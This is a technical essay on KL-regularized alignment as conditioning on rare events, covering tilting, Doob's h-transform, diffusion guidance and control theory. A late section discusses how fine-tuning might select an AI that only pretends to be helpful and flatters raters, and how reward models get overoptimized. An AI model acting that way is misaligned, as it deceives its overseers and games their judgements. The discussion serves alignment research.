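# KL-regularized alignment as conditioning a stochastic process on a rare event

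## How a reward and a KL penalty define a new distribution

KL-regularized alignment is a family of methods for changing what a generative model tends to produce. The developer starts with a trained model, chooses a reward that scores finished outputs, and looks for a new distribution over outputs that has a higher expected reward but stays close to the original. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new distribution is from the original. Developers use this approach to fit language models to human preferences and to train them on problems whose answers a program can check. The same mathematics applies to steering image generators towards pictures with a desired property.

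The ideal solution is the original model's distribution, reweighted so that high-reward outputs become more probable. If the original model almost never produces such outputs, the reweighted distribution can be very close to the one obtained by sampling from the original model repeatedly and keeping only the rare successes. Probability theory also describes random processes conditioned on rare events, and it includes a classical construction, Doob's h-transform, for steering such a process one step at a time.

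### Two kinds of random process

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampler draws one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. With the prompt held fixed, the probability of a finished text y is the product of the probabilities along the way:

p(y) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) · …

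Dorman, Gillman and colleagues take this view in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026). They are physicists and call the token sequence a trajectory, as they would the path of a particle.

A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, produces its output differently. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) describes the method. During training, the developer adds more and more Gaussian noise to real data until almost only noise remains, and a network learns to estimate, from a noisy example, the average of the clean examples that could have produced it. To generate an image, the sampler reverses this process. It starts with noise, takes a small step in the direction indicated by the network's estimate, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats. Each run traces a path from noise to an image, and many runs give a distribution over images.

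A finished text records every step of the path that produced it, so anyone with access to the model can calculate the text's probability by multiplying the probabilities of those steps. But many noise paths can end at the same picture, so the picture's probability density is an integral over all of them. This difference doesn't affect most of the theory. Let p be the *reference model*, which is the model before alignment, and let p(y) be the probability it gives to a finished output y. For pictures, the sums below are integrals.

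### The reward and the penalty

The reward r(y) is a number assigned to a finished output y. It often comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on human comparisons of paired answers to predict which answer people prefer. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calls this kind of reward an imperfect proxy for what users want, because both the annotations and the training are noisy. The reward can instead come from an automatic checker that gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses the algorithm that DeepSeek used with such rewards to train its reasoning model R1. The formula for the objective is the same whatever the source of r, as Fan (2026) points out in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*.

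The standard argument against simply maximizing average reward, given by Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, is that the model can end up producing only one text. If a single output has the highest reward, the maximizer puts all its probability on that output, even when the reward is perfect. Dymetman (2026) describes a related problem with pass/fail rewards in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. Every distribution confined to passing outputs gets the full average reward of 1, so a model that always repeats the same correct answer gets the same average reward as one that keeps all the variety of the reference model.

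The KL penalty removes both problems. For a candidate distribution q,

KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log(q(y) / p(y))],

where E_q means the average over outputs drawn from q. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p are the same distribution. It is also lopsided. Take p to be a fair coin and q a coin that always lands heads: KL(q ‖ p) is log 2, about 0.69 nats. Swap the two and the divergence is infinite, because the fair coin lands tails half the time and the other coin never does. In alignment, p sits in the second place, so an infinite penalty falls on any q that produces outputs the reference model could never produce.

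The objective is then

J(q) = E_q[r(y)] − β · KL(q ‖ p).

The *KL coefficient* β > 0 is the price of each nat. When β is small, movement is cheap and the optimization is strong. (Conventions vary: Lu writes β for the inverse of this quantity.)

### The optimum in a few lines

Define the *partition function*, which is just the reference model's average of the exponentiated reward,

Z = E_p[exp(r(y)/β)],

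and suppose it is finite. Then the *tilted distribution*

p_β(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

is a proper probability distribution, since dividing by Z makes the total come to one. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β log Z + β log(p_β(y) / p(y)).

Now average this over q and subtract the penalty, β · E_q[log(q(y)/p(y))]. The terms in log p(y) cancel, and what remains is

J(q) = β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ p_β).

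The first term does not depend on q. Because KL divergence is non-negative, the second term is never positive, and it is zero only at q = p_β. So the tilted distribution is the unique maximizer, and the best attainable score is β log Z. This requires Z to be finite, a condition explained in a companion note, Dymetman's *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026). The condition holds for any reward that is bounded above, but an unbounded reward can make Z infinite, in which case the tilted distribution does not exist. The same note traces the formula to work on optimal control by Kappen and Todorov in 2005 and 2007, which language model researchers largely rediscovered.

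The identity also applies when training can reach only some distributions, as with any real network. Maximizing J over those distributions is the same as minimizing KL(q ‖ p_β) over them, and a policy's score falls short of the maximum over all distributions by exactly β times its divergence from the target.

For any two outputs y and y′, tilting multiplies the ratio of y's probability to y′'s by exp((r(y) − r(y′))/β). Outputs with equal reward keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model, and an output with probability zero stays at zero. Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the target, because the resulting factor cancels on division by Z.

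The tilted distribution is the optimum of the objective, and a trained model may differ from it substantially. Fan notes that commonly used algorithms optimize surrogates for J, and Dymetman cites recent training recipes that drop the KL penalty. For those recipes, the tilted distribution is at best a point of comparison. The target distribution and its partition function Z also depend on the prompt, so a model that answers many prompts has a separate target and Z for each.

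### Restricting the model to an event

There is a blunter way to change a distribution. Choose a set A of acceptable outputs, discard everything else, and rescale:

p(y | A) = p(y) / P(A) for y in A, and 0 otherwise,

where P(A) is the reference model's probability of producing an output in A. This is *hard conditioning*, and A is the event. A would-be user can carry it out with no training: sample from the reference model until an output lands in A, and keep that one. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never swear but may otherwise carry on as before.

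Its KL cost takes one line. Inside A the ratio p(y | A)/p(y) is always 1/P(A), so the average of its logarithm is

KL(p(· | A) ‖ p) = −log P(A).

If 99 in 100 replies are already free of swearing, conditioning the reference model p on that event gives a distribution with a KL divergence from p of about 0.01 nats. For an event with probability one in a million, the divergence is 13.8 nats. For any distribution q that stays inside A, KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p(· | A)) − log P(A), which is smallest when q = p(· | A). The conditioned distribution is therefore the closest fully acceptable distribution to the reference model. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) uses it as an explicit training target for mathematical reasoning, removing the wrong answers and keeping the relative probabilities of the right ones.

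For a pass/fail reward, hard conditioning and tilting are close relatives. Let A be the set of passing outputs, with r = 1 on A and r = 0 elsewhere. The partition function splits into two pieces,

Z = P(A) · exp(1/β) + 1 − P(A),

and the pass rate under the tilted distribution is P(A) · exp(1/β) / Z. Put in terms of odds, the effect is simpler still: tilting multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β). Within the passing outputs nothing else changes, and the same goes for the failing ones. The tilted distribution is thus a mixture of the reference model conditioned on passing and the reference model conditioned on failing, and β sets only the proportions.

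As β falls towards zero, exp(1/β) grows without limit, the share of failing outputs goes to zero, and the tilted distribution p_β converges to p(· | A). Some failures remain at any positive β, and *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) writes out their probability. Dymetman shows that this probability is also the total variation distance between p_β and p(· | A), meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. KL(p(· | A) ‖ p_β) shrinks to zero, but KL(p_β ‖ p(· | A)) is infinite for every positive β, because p_β still sometimes produces outputs that p(· | A) rules out.

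The limit as β approaches zero also differs from setting β to zero. Setting it to zero removes the penalty, so all the distributions that always pass tie again, whereas any positive β, however small, breaks the tie in favour of the one nearest the reference model.

### One pass in a thousand

Suppose the reference model solves some hard problem once in a thousand attempts, so P(A) = 0.001 and the odds of passing are 1 to 999. The formulas above give these values:

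| KL coefficient β | Factor on the odds, exp(1/β) | Pass rate | KL from the reference model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% | 6.4 |
| hard conditioning | – | 100% | 6.9 |

At β = 1 the pass rate barely changes, because the reward for a pass is equivalent to one nat, while turning failures into passes requires a KL divergence of nearly seven. Most of the change comes between β = 0.2 and β = 0.1, and the pass rate crosses one half near β = 0.145. At β = 0.1 the tilted distribution has a KL divergence of 6.4 nats from the base distribution, compared with 6.9 for hard conditioning, and for most purposes the tilted and conditioned distributions would be hard to tell apart.

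Comparing values of the objective shows when conditioning is a fair description of the optimum. At β = 0.1, hard conditioning scores 1 − 0.1 × 6.9, or about 0.309, against 0.314 for the tilted distribution. At β = 0.2, it scores −0.38, which is worse than the unchanged reference model's 0.001. With a moderate β like this, the optimum is a slightly improved reference model that still fails most of the time, so conditioning describes it poorly.

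The effect of a given β is therefore hard to judge without knowing the reference model's pass rate. Dymetman calculates that reaching a 90% pass rate requires β = 0.45 if the reference model passes half the time, and β = 0.23 if it passes a tenth of the time. In the present example, it requires a β of about 0.11.

Dorman and colleagues define rare events as both important and atypical, where "atypical" here is relative to the model that does the sampling. A correct proof that is routine for a mathematician may be rare for a given network. If each draw independently lands in A with probability P(A), the first success takes 1/P(A) draws on average, which is 1,000 here. Cohen (2026) notes this relationship in *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork*, which compares ways to find such events. There is still a 37% chance that 1,000 draws contain no pass. Getting at least one pass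 with 95% probability takes about 3,000 draws, a figure that also appears in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a study of how often language models reproduce passages of their training text.

A run of failures can also make an estimate of Z far too low. Suppose someone estimates Z at β = 0.1 by averaging exp(r/β) over 1,000 samples from the reference model. The true value is about 23. If no sample passes, every term in the average is 1, so the estimate is exactly 1, and nothing in the sample shows that it is wrong.

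Longer outputs make this worse quickly. Suppose every token in a text must meet some condition, and each does so independently with probability 0.93. A 100-token text then qualifies about 7 times in 10,000, and a 200-token text about once in two million. The KL divergence only doubles, from 7.3 nats to 14.5, while the expected number of draws rises from about 1,400 to about two million. A sampler that could intervene at each token would produce a qualifying text in a single run, with exactly the conditioned distribution, by ruling out the bad tokens and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. This is easy only because the condition applies to each token separately. A reward on the finished output usually can't be split up this way, so the sampler must account for how each possible next token affects the prospects for the rest of the text.

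## The exact controller that produces the target step by step

The tilted target distribution assigns probabilities to complete outputs, but a sampler must choose each token before the later ones exist. It therefore needs a rule that converts the reference model's next-token probabilities into the target's.

Software that makes language models write valid code or database queries often takes a shortcut. At each step, it masks every token that cannot lead to valid text, then rescales the probabilities of the rest. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the error in this with a small example. A model writes five binary digits, each 0 or 1 with probability one half. The valid strings are 00000 and all sixteen strings that begin with 1. The reference model makes these 17 strings equally likely, so conditioning on validity should give each a probability of 1/17. But the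 mask allows both opening digits, because each begins some valid string, and leaves their probabilities at one half. After an opening 0, only zeros remain possible, so 00000 appears half the time.

The correct probability of an opening 0 is 1/17. Calculating it requires the probability that the string will be valid given each possible first digit.

### The h-function and the next-token rule

Let x be a prefix, meaning the tokens so far, and let xv be that prefix with the token v added. The *h-function* is the reference model's average of the exponentiated reward over all the ways of finishing x:

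h(x) = E_p[exp(r(y)/β) | y begins with x].

Hard conditioning replaces exp(r(y)/β) with 1 when y is in the event A and with 0 otherwise. Then h(x) is the probability that the reference model, continuing from x, produces a y in A.

A finished output leaves nothing to average, so there h(y) = exp(r(y)/β). All earlier values follow by working backwards:

h(x) = Σ_v p(v | x) · h(xv).

The value at a prefix is the average of the values one token later, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. The value is therefore a martingale under the reference model, meaning that its expected next value equals its current one.

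The *Doob transform* reweights each step by the ratio of successive h-values:

p*(v | x) = p(v | x) · h(xv) / h(x).

These new probabilities sum to one because of the recursion. For a hard event, *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives the rule from Bayes' theorem. The chance of v given eventual success is the chance of v, times the chance of success after v, divided by the chance of success before v. In the five-digit example, h is 17/32 before any digit is generated, 1/16 after a first digit of 0, and 1 after a first digit of 1. The rule therefore gives a first digit of 0 the probability ½ · (1/16) / (17/32), which is 1/17.

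To see that the rule also produces the tilted distribution, multiply it along a whole output:

p(y₁) · h(y₁)/h(∅) · p(y₂ | y₁) · h(y₁y₂)/h(y₁) · …

Here ∅ is the empty prefix. Each intermediate h-value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they all cancel, leaving p(y) · h(y) / h(∅). The numerator h(y) is exp(r(y)/β), and h(∅), an average over all outputs, is the partition function Z. The product is therefore p_β(y). Lu proves the corresponding result for diffusion models with the same cancellation.

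Stopping the product early gives the target's probability of a prefix, p(x) · h(x) / Z. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) start from this in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. They look for a function that turns the reference model's distribution over prefixes into the target's. The optimal function is h, up to a constant factor.

A constant factor in h does not affect the next-token rule either. If every h(xv) after a given x were ten times too large, rescaling would remove the error. Only differences in h between the candidate tokens matter. So, as *Attention Meets Reachability* proves, masking agrees with true conditioning at a prefix if and only if h is the same for every permitted next token.

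### Three tokens, worked through

Suppose a model answers a puzzle in three tokens. It opens with "Clearly" 99 times in 100 and with "Suppose" once in 100. The second token is m or n, which stand for two ways of continuing. The third is the answer, which earns reward 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Let β be about 0.145, the value at which exp(1/β) is 1,001. Then h(x) is 1 plus 1,000 times the chance of a right answer from x.

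The probabilities in this table are those of the last token in each row, given the tokens before it.

| Prefix | Reference probability | Chance of a right answer | h | Tilted probability | Probability given a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | – | 0.299% | 3.99 | – | – |
| Clearly | 0.99 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.496 | 0.331 |
| Suppose | 0.01 | 20% | 201 | 0.504 | 0.669 |
| Clearly m | 0.9 | 0% | 1 | 0.45 | 0 |
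| Clearly n | 0.1 | 1% | 11 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Suppose m | 0.5 | 10% | 101 | 0.251 | 0.25 |
| Suppose n | 0.5 | 30% | 301 | 0.749 | 0.75 |
| Clearly n right | 0.01 | 100% | 1,001 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Suppose m right | 0.1 | 100% | 1,001 | 0.991 | 1 |
| Suppose n right | 0.3 | 100% | 1,001 | 0.998 | 1 |

Wrong answers take the remaining probability in the last three cases, and "Clearly m" always ends in a wrong answer. The h column fills from the bottom up: h(Clearly) = 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 11 = 2 and h(Suppose) = 0.5 · 101 + 0.5 · 301 = 201, so h(∅) = 0.99 · 2 + 0.01 · 201 = 3.99. The telescoping can be checked along "Clearly n right", where the new probabilities multiply to 0.496 · 0.55 · 0.91 = 0.248. Tilting the finished output directly gives the same value, 0.00099 · 1,001 / 3.99 = 0.248.

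The share of texts that open with "Suppose" rises from 1% to slightly more than half, although the reward depends only on a token two places later. The h-value of "Suppose" is about a hundred times that of "Clearly", which is enough to offset the 99 to 1 odds against "Suppose". Under hard conditioning, two thirds of the texts open with "Suppose".

The tilted model gives a right answer 75% of the time, against 0.3% for the reference model. Most of that gain depends on the early tokens. A sampler that kept the reference probabilities for the first two tokens and applied the new rule only to the third would be right 10% of the time. 89% of its texts would begin with "Clearly m", which rules out a right answer.

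The effect can be extreme in real models. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, had the open model Qwen3-8B write strings of 16 balanced brackets, nested at most three deep. They found a total variation distance of 0.996 between the distribution that masking produces and the exact conditional distribution, where 1 means no overlap.

### The soft value

The *soft value* expresses h in units of reward:

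V(x) = β log h(x).

In terms of V, the next-token rule is p*(v | x) = p(v | x) · exp((V(xv) − V(x))/β). At the empty prefix, V equals β log Z, the maximum of the KL-regularized objective. At any prefix x, V(x) is the maximum, over distributions of continuations, of the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence of the continuation from p(· | x).

Taking logarithms in the recursion for h gives

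V(x) = β log Σ_v p(v | x) · exp(V(xv)/β).

This is a form of the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation, the basic recursion of sequential decision theory, defines the value of a situation by the best next move. The soft version replaces the maximum over moves with a smoothed one. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the ordinary maximum returns as the regularization coefficient β goes to zero. At very large β, the formula becomes a plain average.

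The soft value V can be far from the average reward. After "Suppose", the reference model's average reward is 0.2, but V is 0.77, because from there a modest KL divergence from the reference model is enough to get a right answer almost every time. At the start, V is 0.20, which is the tilted distribution's expected reward of 0.75 minus 0.145 times its KL divergence of 3.80 nats.

### The same construction for diffusion models

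A diffusion sampler moves through continuous space, so its rule changes a direction of travel where the token rule changes a list of probabilities. Let time t run from 0, at pure noise, to 1, at the finished picture. In the limit of very small steps, the reference sampler follows a stochastic differential equation,

dX = b(X, t) dt + σ dW.

The drift b is the average direction of movement, and dW is fresh Gaussian noise, which σ scales. The h-function is again an average over the futures of the reference process:

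h(x, t) = E_p[exp(r(X₁)/β) | X_t = x].

Consider one short step from x. Under the reference process, the next point x′ has a Gaussian distribution with mean x + b dt and variance σ² dt. The Doob transform multiplies its density by h(x′)/h(x). Over so short a distance log h is nearly a straight line, so the ratio is close to exp(∇log h · (x′ − x)), where ∇ means the gradient in x. Multiplying a Gaussian density by such a factor shifts its mean by the variance times the gradient and leaves its spread alone. The transformed process is therefore

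dX = (b + σ² ∇log h) dt + σ dW.

If the noise differs between directions, σ² becomes the noise covariance matrix. *DEFT* (Denker, Vargas and colleagues) gives this result for a hard event and then extends it to soft evidence, such as a blurred or noisy measurement of an image that the model must reconstruct.

Lu derives the same correction from the score, the gradient of the log density of noisy images, which the network has learned to estimate. Adding noise to the tilted distribution gives the reference model's noisy density times h, divided by Z, so the score of the tilted process is the reference score plus ∇log h. Practitioners call this kind of correction *guidance*.

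For Brownian motion, which has no drift of its own, we can compute the controller by hand in some cases. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues, 2026) works out the Brownian bridge, in which the path must end at a given point y. That event has probability zero, so the derivation uses a small target around y and shrinks it. Up to a factor that depends only on time, h is then proportional to exp(−(y − x)²/(2σ²(1 − t))), and the added drift is (y − x)/(1 − t). This is the velocity that would take the particle to y at exactly time 1, and from any given distance it grows without limit as t approaches 1. A soft version replaces the fixed endpoint with a reward equal to the final position. Then log h has slope 1/β everywhere, so the added drift is constant at σ²/β.

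Many image samplers run without fresh noise, along a deterministic flow that passes through the same densities as the random process. The correction for that flow is half as large as the one for the random process. Blumenthal and colleagues write the flow's velocity as the drift minus (σ²/2) ∇log ρ, where ρ is the density at that moment. The transform adds σ² ∇log h to the drift and ∇log h to ∇log ρ, so the second change cancels half of the first. The velocity gains (σ²/2) ∇log h, provided that the sampler also draws its starting noise from the tilted process.

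### Control theory

The continuous form of the recursion for h is a linear differential equation,

∂h/∂t + b · ∇h + (σ²/2) ∇²h = 0,

with h = exp(r/β) at the final time. Substituting h = exp(V/β) and dividing by h/β gives

∂V/∂t + b · ∇V + (σ²/2) ∇²V + (σ²/2β) |∇V|² = 0.

The last term makes this equation nonlinear. It is a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the equation that optimal control theory uses for the best total reward still obtainable from each state. Such equations normally contain a maximum over the possible controls. If a controller may add any push u to the drift, at a running cost of β|u|²/(2σ²), the maximum is

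max_u { u · ∇V − β|u|²/(2σ²) } = (σ²/2β) |∇V|².

The best push is u = σ² ∇V/β, which is σ² ∇log h, the drift that the Doob transform adds.

The quadratic cost comes from the KL penalty. In one short step, the controlled and reference processes have Gaussian distributions with the same variance σ² dt and with means u dt apart. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is the squared distance between the means divided by twice the variance, or |u|² dt/(2σ²). Adding up the steps gives a consequence of Girsanov's theorem, which relates the probabilities of whole paths under two different drifts:

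KL(controlled paths ‖ reference paths) = E[∫ |u|²/(2σ²) dt],

where the average runs over the controlled paths. This holds only when both processes have the same noise. As *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* notes, changing anything other than the drift makes the path divergence infinite in continuous time.

Adding a constant drift of σ²/β for one unit of time produces a process whose KL divergence from the original is σ²/(2β²) nats. Conditioning on an event A produces a KL divergence of −log P(A), which is infinite for the Brownian bridge because it conditions on an event of probability zero.

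The divergence between the paths of two processes can exceed the divergence between their final outputs, because the processes may reach the same outputs by different paths. At the optimum, the two divergences are equal because the ratio of controlled to original path probabilities, exp(r/β)/Z, depends only on the final output. The controller therefore adds no divergence by changing how the process reaches a given output.

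For token sequences, the total KL divergence is also the expected sum of the divergences at each token. In the puzzle example, the first token contributes 1.63 nats, the second 0.38 and the third 1.79, which add up to the 3.80 nats above.

### Where the construction came from

Joseph Doob introduced the h-transform in the 1950s to describe Brownian motion conditioned on where it leaves a region. The h stands for "harmonic", meaning that the function's value at each point is an average of the values around it. Taking the logarithm is an older idea, which a note in Kappen's *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* credits to Schrödinger. In the early 1930s, Schrödinger asked how a cloud of diffusing particles most probably moved between two observed configurations.

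Wendell Fleming introduced the logarithmic transformation to stochastic control in the late 1970s. He showed that the logarithm of the small probability that a slightly noisy system escapes from a region is, up to sign and scale, the value function of a control problem. In 1991 Paolo Dai Pra connected this with Schrödinger's question by showing that the process Schrödinger sought is the one a controller produces when it reaches the required endpoints with the least quadratic effort.

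Those works mostly used control to study random processes. Kappen used the relation to compute controls in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (2005). The usual method solves the nonlinear equation backwards from the final time. Once the equation is linear, its solution is an average over forward runs of the uncontrolled process, which simulation can estimate.

Kappen also described cases in which the best control changes qualitatively with the noise level. Suppose a Brownian particle must end at either +1 or −1. The Doob drift at position x, with time τ remaining, is (tanh(x/(σ²τ)) − x)/τ. While σ²τ is above 1, this drift pushes the particle back towards the middle, since with so much noise still to come, choosing a target early would probably waste effort. Once σ²τ falls below 1, the drift pushes the particle towards the nearer target.

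Emanuel Todorov developed the discrete-time version in work that includes *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009). In his linearly solvable decision problems, the controller can choose any transition probabilities, and their KL divergence from a passive process is added to the cost. A "desirability function", the exponential of minus the optimal future cost, then satisfies a linear recursion. Text generation fits this scheme with the reference model as the passive process, a reward only at the end, and desirability in the role of h.

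Sergey Levine's 2018 tutorial presented the link to a machine-learning audience under the name "control as inference". The tutorial treats the exponentiated reward as the probability of a fictitious observation that the behaviour was optimal, and finds good actions by conditioning on that observation. Later papers on generative models give h many names. Zhao and colleagues call it a twist function, *Attention Meets Reachability* calls it a survival function, and Nie and colleagues call it future validity.

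### Why the exact controller is out of reach

The recursion for h has to cover every continuation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 200 tokens still to write, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ continuations. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) calls the computation intractable for standard language models for this reason. Even a perfect oracle that evaluated h for one prefix at a time would need 100,000 evaluations to choose a single token, because h has to be compared across the whole vocabulary.

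The recursion becomes short when many prefixes share the same value of h. In the five-digit example, every prefix that begins with 1 has h = 1. Language models generally don't allow this shortcut, because any earlier word can affect what follows. Nie and colleagues prove that computing h exactly is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as program code, even when the reference model draws each token independently of the others. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula.

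For diffusion models, h solves a differential equation with one dimension for each number in the image. Lu points out that solving it is no easier than computing the average that defines h. Working systems therefore estimate h with trained networks or from a few predicted endpoints.

Anyone who could compute h exactly at every prefix would also know the partition function Z, because Z is the value of h at the empty prefix. For a hard event, Z is the probability of the event itself, which Nie and colleagues put at about one in ten million for Qwen3-8B and their bracket strings. One could also compute Z from a single output y of the exact controller, given the probability p*(y) with which the controller produced it, because Z = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / p*(y). For "Clearly n right", that is 0.00099 · 1,001 / 0.248, or about 3.99.

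## Three readings: inference, optimization and simulation

The formulas for the tilted distribution and the Doob transform don't depend on what the reward represents, but researchers disagree about what they describe. Some treat the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. Others treat the reward as a score to raise and the KL term as a penalty that limits the damage from raising it. Physicists who study rare events see the formulas as a way to steer a simulation towards outcomes it would seldom reach. Each group worries about different failures.

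### Inference: the target as a posterior

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and reward. In RL terms, a language model is a policy, or rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected reward. Korbak and colleagues think these terms suit language models badly. A language model is a generative model, which spreads probability over many texts, and a developer who fine-tunes it usually wants to keep most of that spread.

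Their argument starts with how a model trained to maximize reward without a penalty collapses onto a single text. They distinguish this from two familiar problems in RL, poor exploration and faulty rewards, because fixing both would not prevent the collapse. Researchers have reported the symptoms, less fluent and less varied output, in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation. In an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, any text containing the word "Paris" earned a reward of 1. The trained model produced texts that mention Paris as often as possible, although repeating the word earned no extra reward.

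Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution is useful even for tasks, such as translation, that might seem to call for a single best answer, because it also shows how uncertain the model is. They add that the most probable output is often poor, and that methods that compare several sampled answers can improve on it.

The inference reading starts from Bayes' theorem, which says that a posterior is proportional to a prior times a likelihood. If the reference model p is the prior and exp(r/β) is the likelihood, then the tilted distribution is the posterior and the partition function Z is the overall probability of the evidence. Dividing the KL-regularized objective J by β gives the evidence lower bound, whose maximum is log Z. Maximizing this bound is *variational inference*, which approximates an intractable posterior by the closest member of a manageable family, here the distributions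 that the network can represent. On this reading, the KL penalty needs no separate justification as a safeguard, because without it, maximizing the objective would not approximate any posterior.

One can still call the procedure RL by labeling r(y) + β log(p(y)/q(y)) a reward, since the objective is its expected value. But this "reward" depends on the policy q itself, and nothing in RL explains why anyone would choose it. Korbak and colleagues also describe what they call a double dissociation: RL without the penalty degenerates, while some methods that minimize a divergence without being RL work well. One such method, generative distributional control, minimizes KL(p_β ‖ q), where the target p_β is the first argument. This divergence is an average over the target's outputs, whereas RL averages over the model's own. Since the method's results are comparable to those of KL-regularized RL,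 they credit the success of both to divergence minimization.

The first half of that argument has weakened since 2022 because some recipes for training reasoning models now omit the KL penalty. A defender can answer that training often keeps the model near the reference model in other ways, such as small steps or early stopping, but these methods don't target the exact posterior.

The inference reading separates the choice of target from the method of approximating it, a practical advantage that doesn't depend on the double dissociation. Fine-tuning and filtering (discarding unacceptable samples) are then two ways to approximate the same posterior. A developer could use a slow but accurate method to draw samples from a proposed target before doing any training. If those samples are bad, the target is wrong, and a better training algorithm won't help.

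Fan is more guarded, calling the optimum a Gibbs posterior and exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood, which is used like a likelihood but need not be the probability of any actual observation. A form of supervised training has the same target. It draws outputs from the reference model, weights each by exp(r/β), and trains the network to imitate the weighted sample. In Fan's experiments with Qwen3 models, methods with equally fine-grained learning signals made nearly identical updates when good outputs were well represented in the samples, but different updates when good outputs were scarce.

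### Fine-tuning as the choice of a condition

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, extend the inference reading to what a network has learned about the world. They consider the possibility that a pretrained language model is a predictor, which infers the circumstances that would have produced a text and continues the text accordingly. Its inferences depend on what it has learned. For example, if a text says that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, while a model that has learned he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there had been an earthquake.

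A prompt directly conditions a model on the text that came first. A reward can impose an indirect condition, such as that the text meets certain criteria. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually combines a learned reward model with RL. The *RLHF conditioning hypothesis* is that the resulting model is still a predictive model, which now implements a particular condition on the pretrained distribution. Hubinger and colleagues call this "plausible, but uncertain". If it is true, much of the work of making a model safe is choosing the right condition. If training instead produces an agent that pursues high reward, a different condition might not change the agent's goal.

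They describe two ways the hypothesis could fail. First, a network that predicts people well must contain some machinery for modelling how people plan. Training on a narrow task might keep that machinery, use it to choose the network's own outputs, and discard the rest of the predictor. Second, fine-tuning has to store the condition in the network's weights, whereas a prompt supplies it from outside. A complicated condition might take more to store than a simple goal plus the ability to work out what earns reward, so fine-tuning might produce the latter instead. They expect a KL penalty, or some continued pretraining during RLHF, to help preserve the predictor.

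Even if the hypothesis holds, the reward may not determine which condition the model adopts. A reward for helpfulness could select "This is a very helpful AI", but also "This is an AI pretending to be helpful". A short calculation shows how little the tilt can do about this. Suppose each text comes from a hidden kind of author c, which the reward cannot see. The tilted probability of that kind of author is

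p_β(c) = p(c) · E_p[exp(r(y)/β) | c] / Z.

Suppose the reference model gives helpful AIs 2% of the probability and pretenders 0.1%, and all their texts receive the same reward. Then the ratio stays at 20 to 1 however small β becomes, even as the two together come to dominate the output. If the pretenders instead flatter the raters and receive 0.3 more reward, then at β = 0.1 the factor exp(0.3/0.1) is about 20, so the two kinds are about equally common. At β = 0.05 pretenders outnumber helpful AIs by about 20 to 1, and this distribution is as correct a posterior as the others.

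Hubinger and colleagues suggest setting the reward to the logarithm of a person's estimated probability that the output has some yes-or-no property. With β = 1, the exponentiated reward equals that probability, so tilting is ordinary Bayesian updating on the property as that person judges it. This makes the condition easier to state, though the person's estimate can still be wrong.

### Optimization: the reward as a fallible score

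A developer who thinks in terms of optimization treats the reward as an imperfect measure of quality and aims for a better model. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert presents the KL penalty as regularization that limits how far training moves the model from its starting point. He notes that best practices differ when the rewards come from automatic checks. On this view, the penalty is worth keeping where it helps but is not theoretically required.

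The objection to the word "posterior" begins with the likelihood, which is the probability of some observation, whereas a reward model reflects the judgements of people who often disagree. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their account. They cite two well-known projects in which annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time, and a third in which annotators and researchers agreed 63% of the time. Training can also find adversarial examples, which are outputs that the reward model scores highly for no good reason.

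Lambert writes that as a model's score from the reward model rises during training, its true quality usually improves at first and later declines. This differs from overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. Here the score keeps rising on new examples too, so testing on held-out examples doesn't reveal the decline if the same reward model scores them.

The KL coefficient β raises a similar difficulty. In a statistical analysis, the noise level describes how the data arose, but a developer chooses β by trying several values and looking at the results. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view offers little help with such choices. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of a judge's probability that an answer is good. Setting β = 0.02 then raises that probability to the fiftieth power, as if fifty independent judges had reached the same verdict.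 Two answers rated 0.9 and 0.8 get weights that differ by a factor of about 360.

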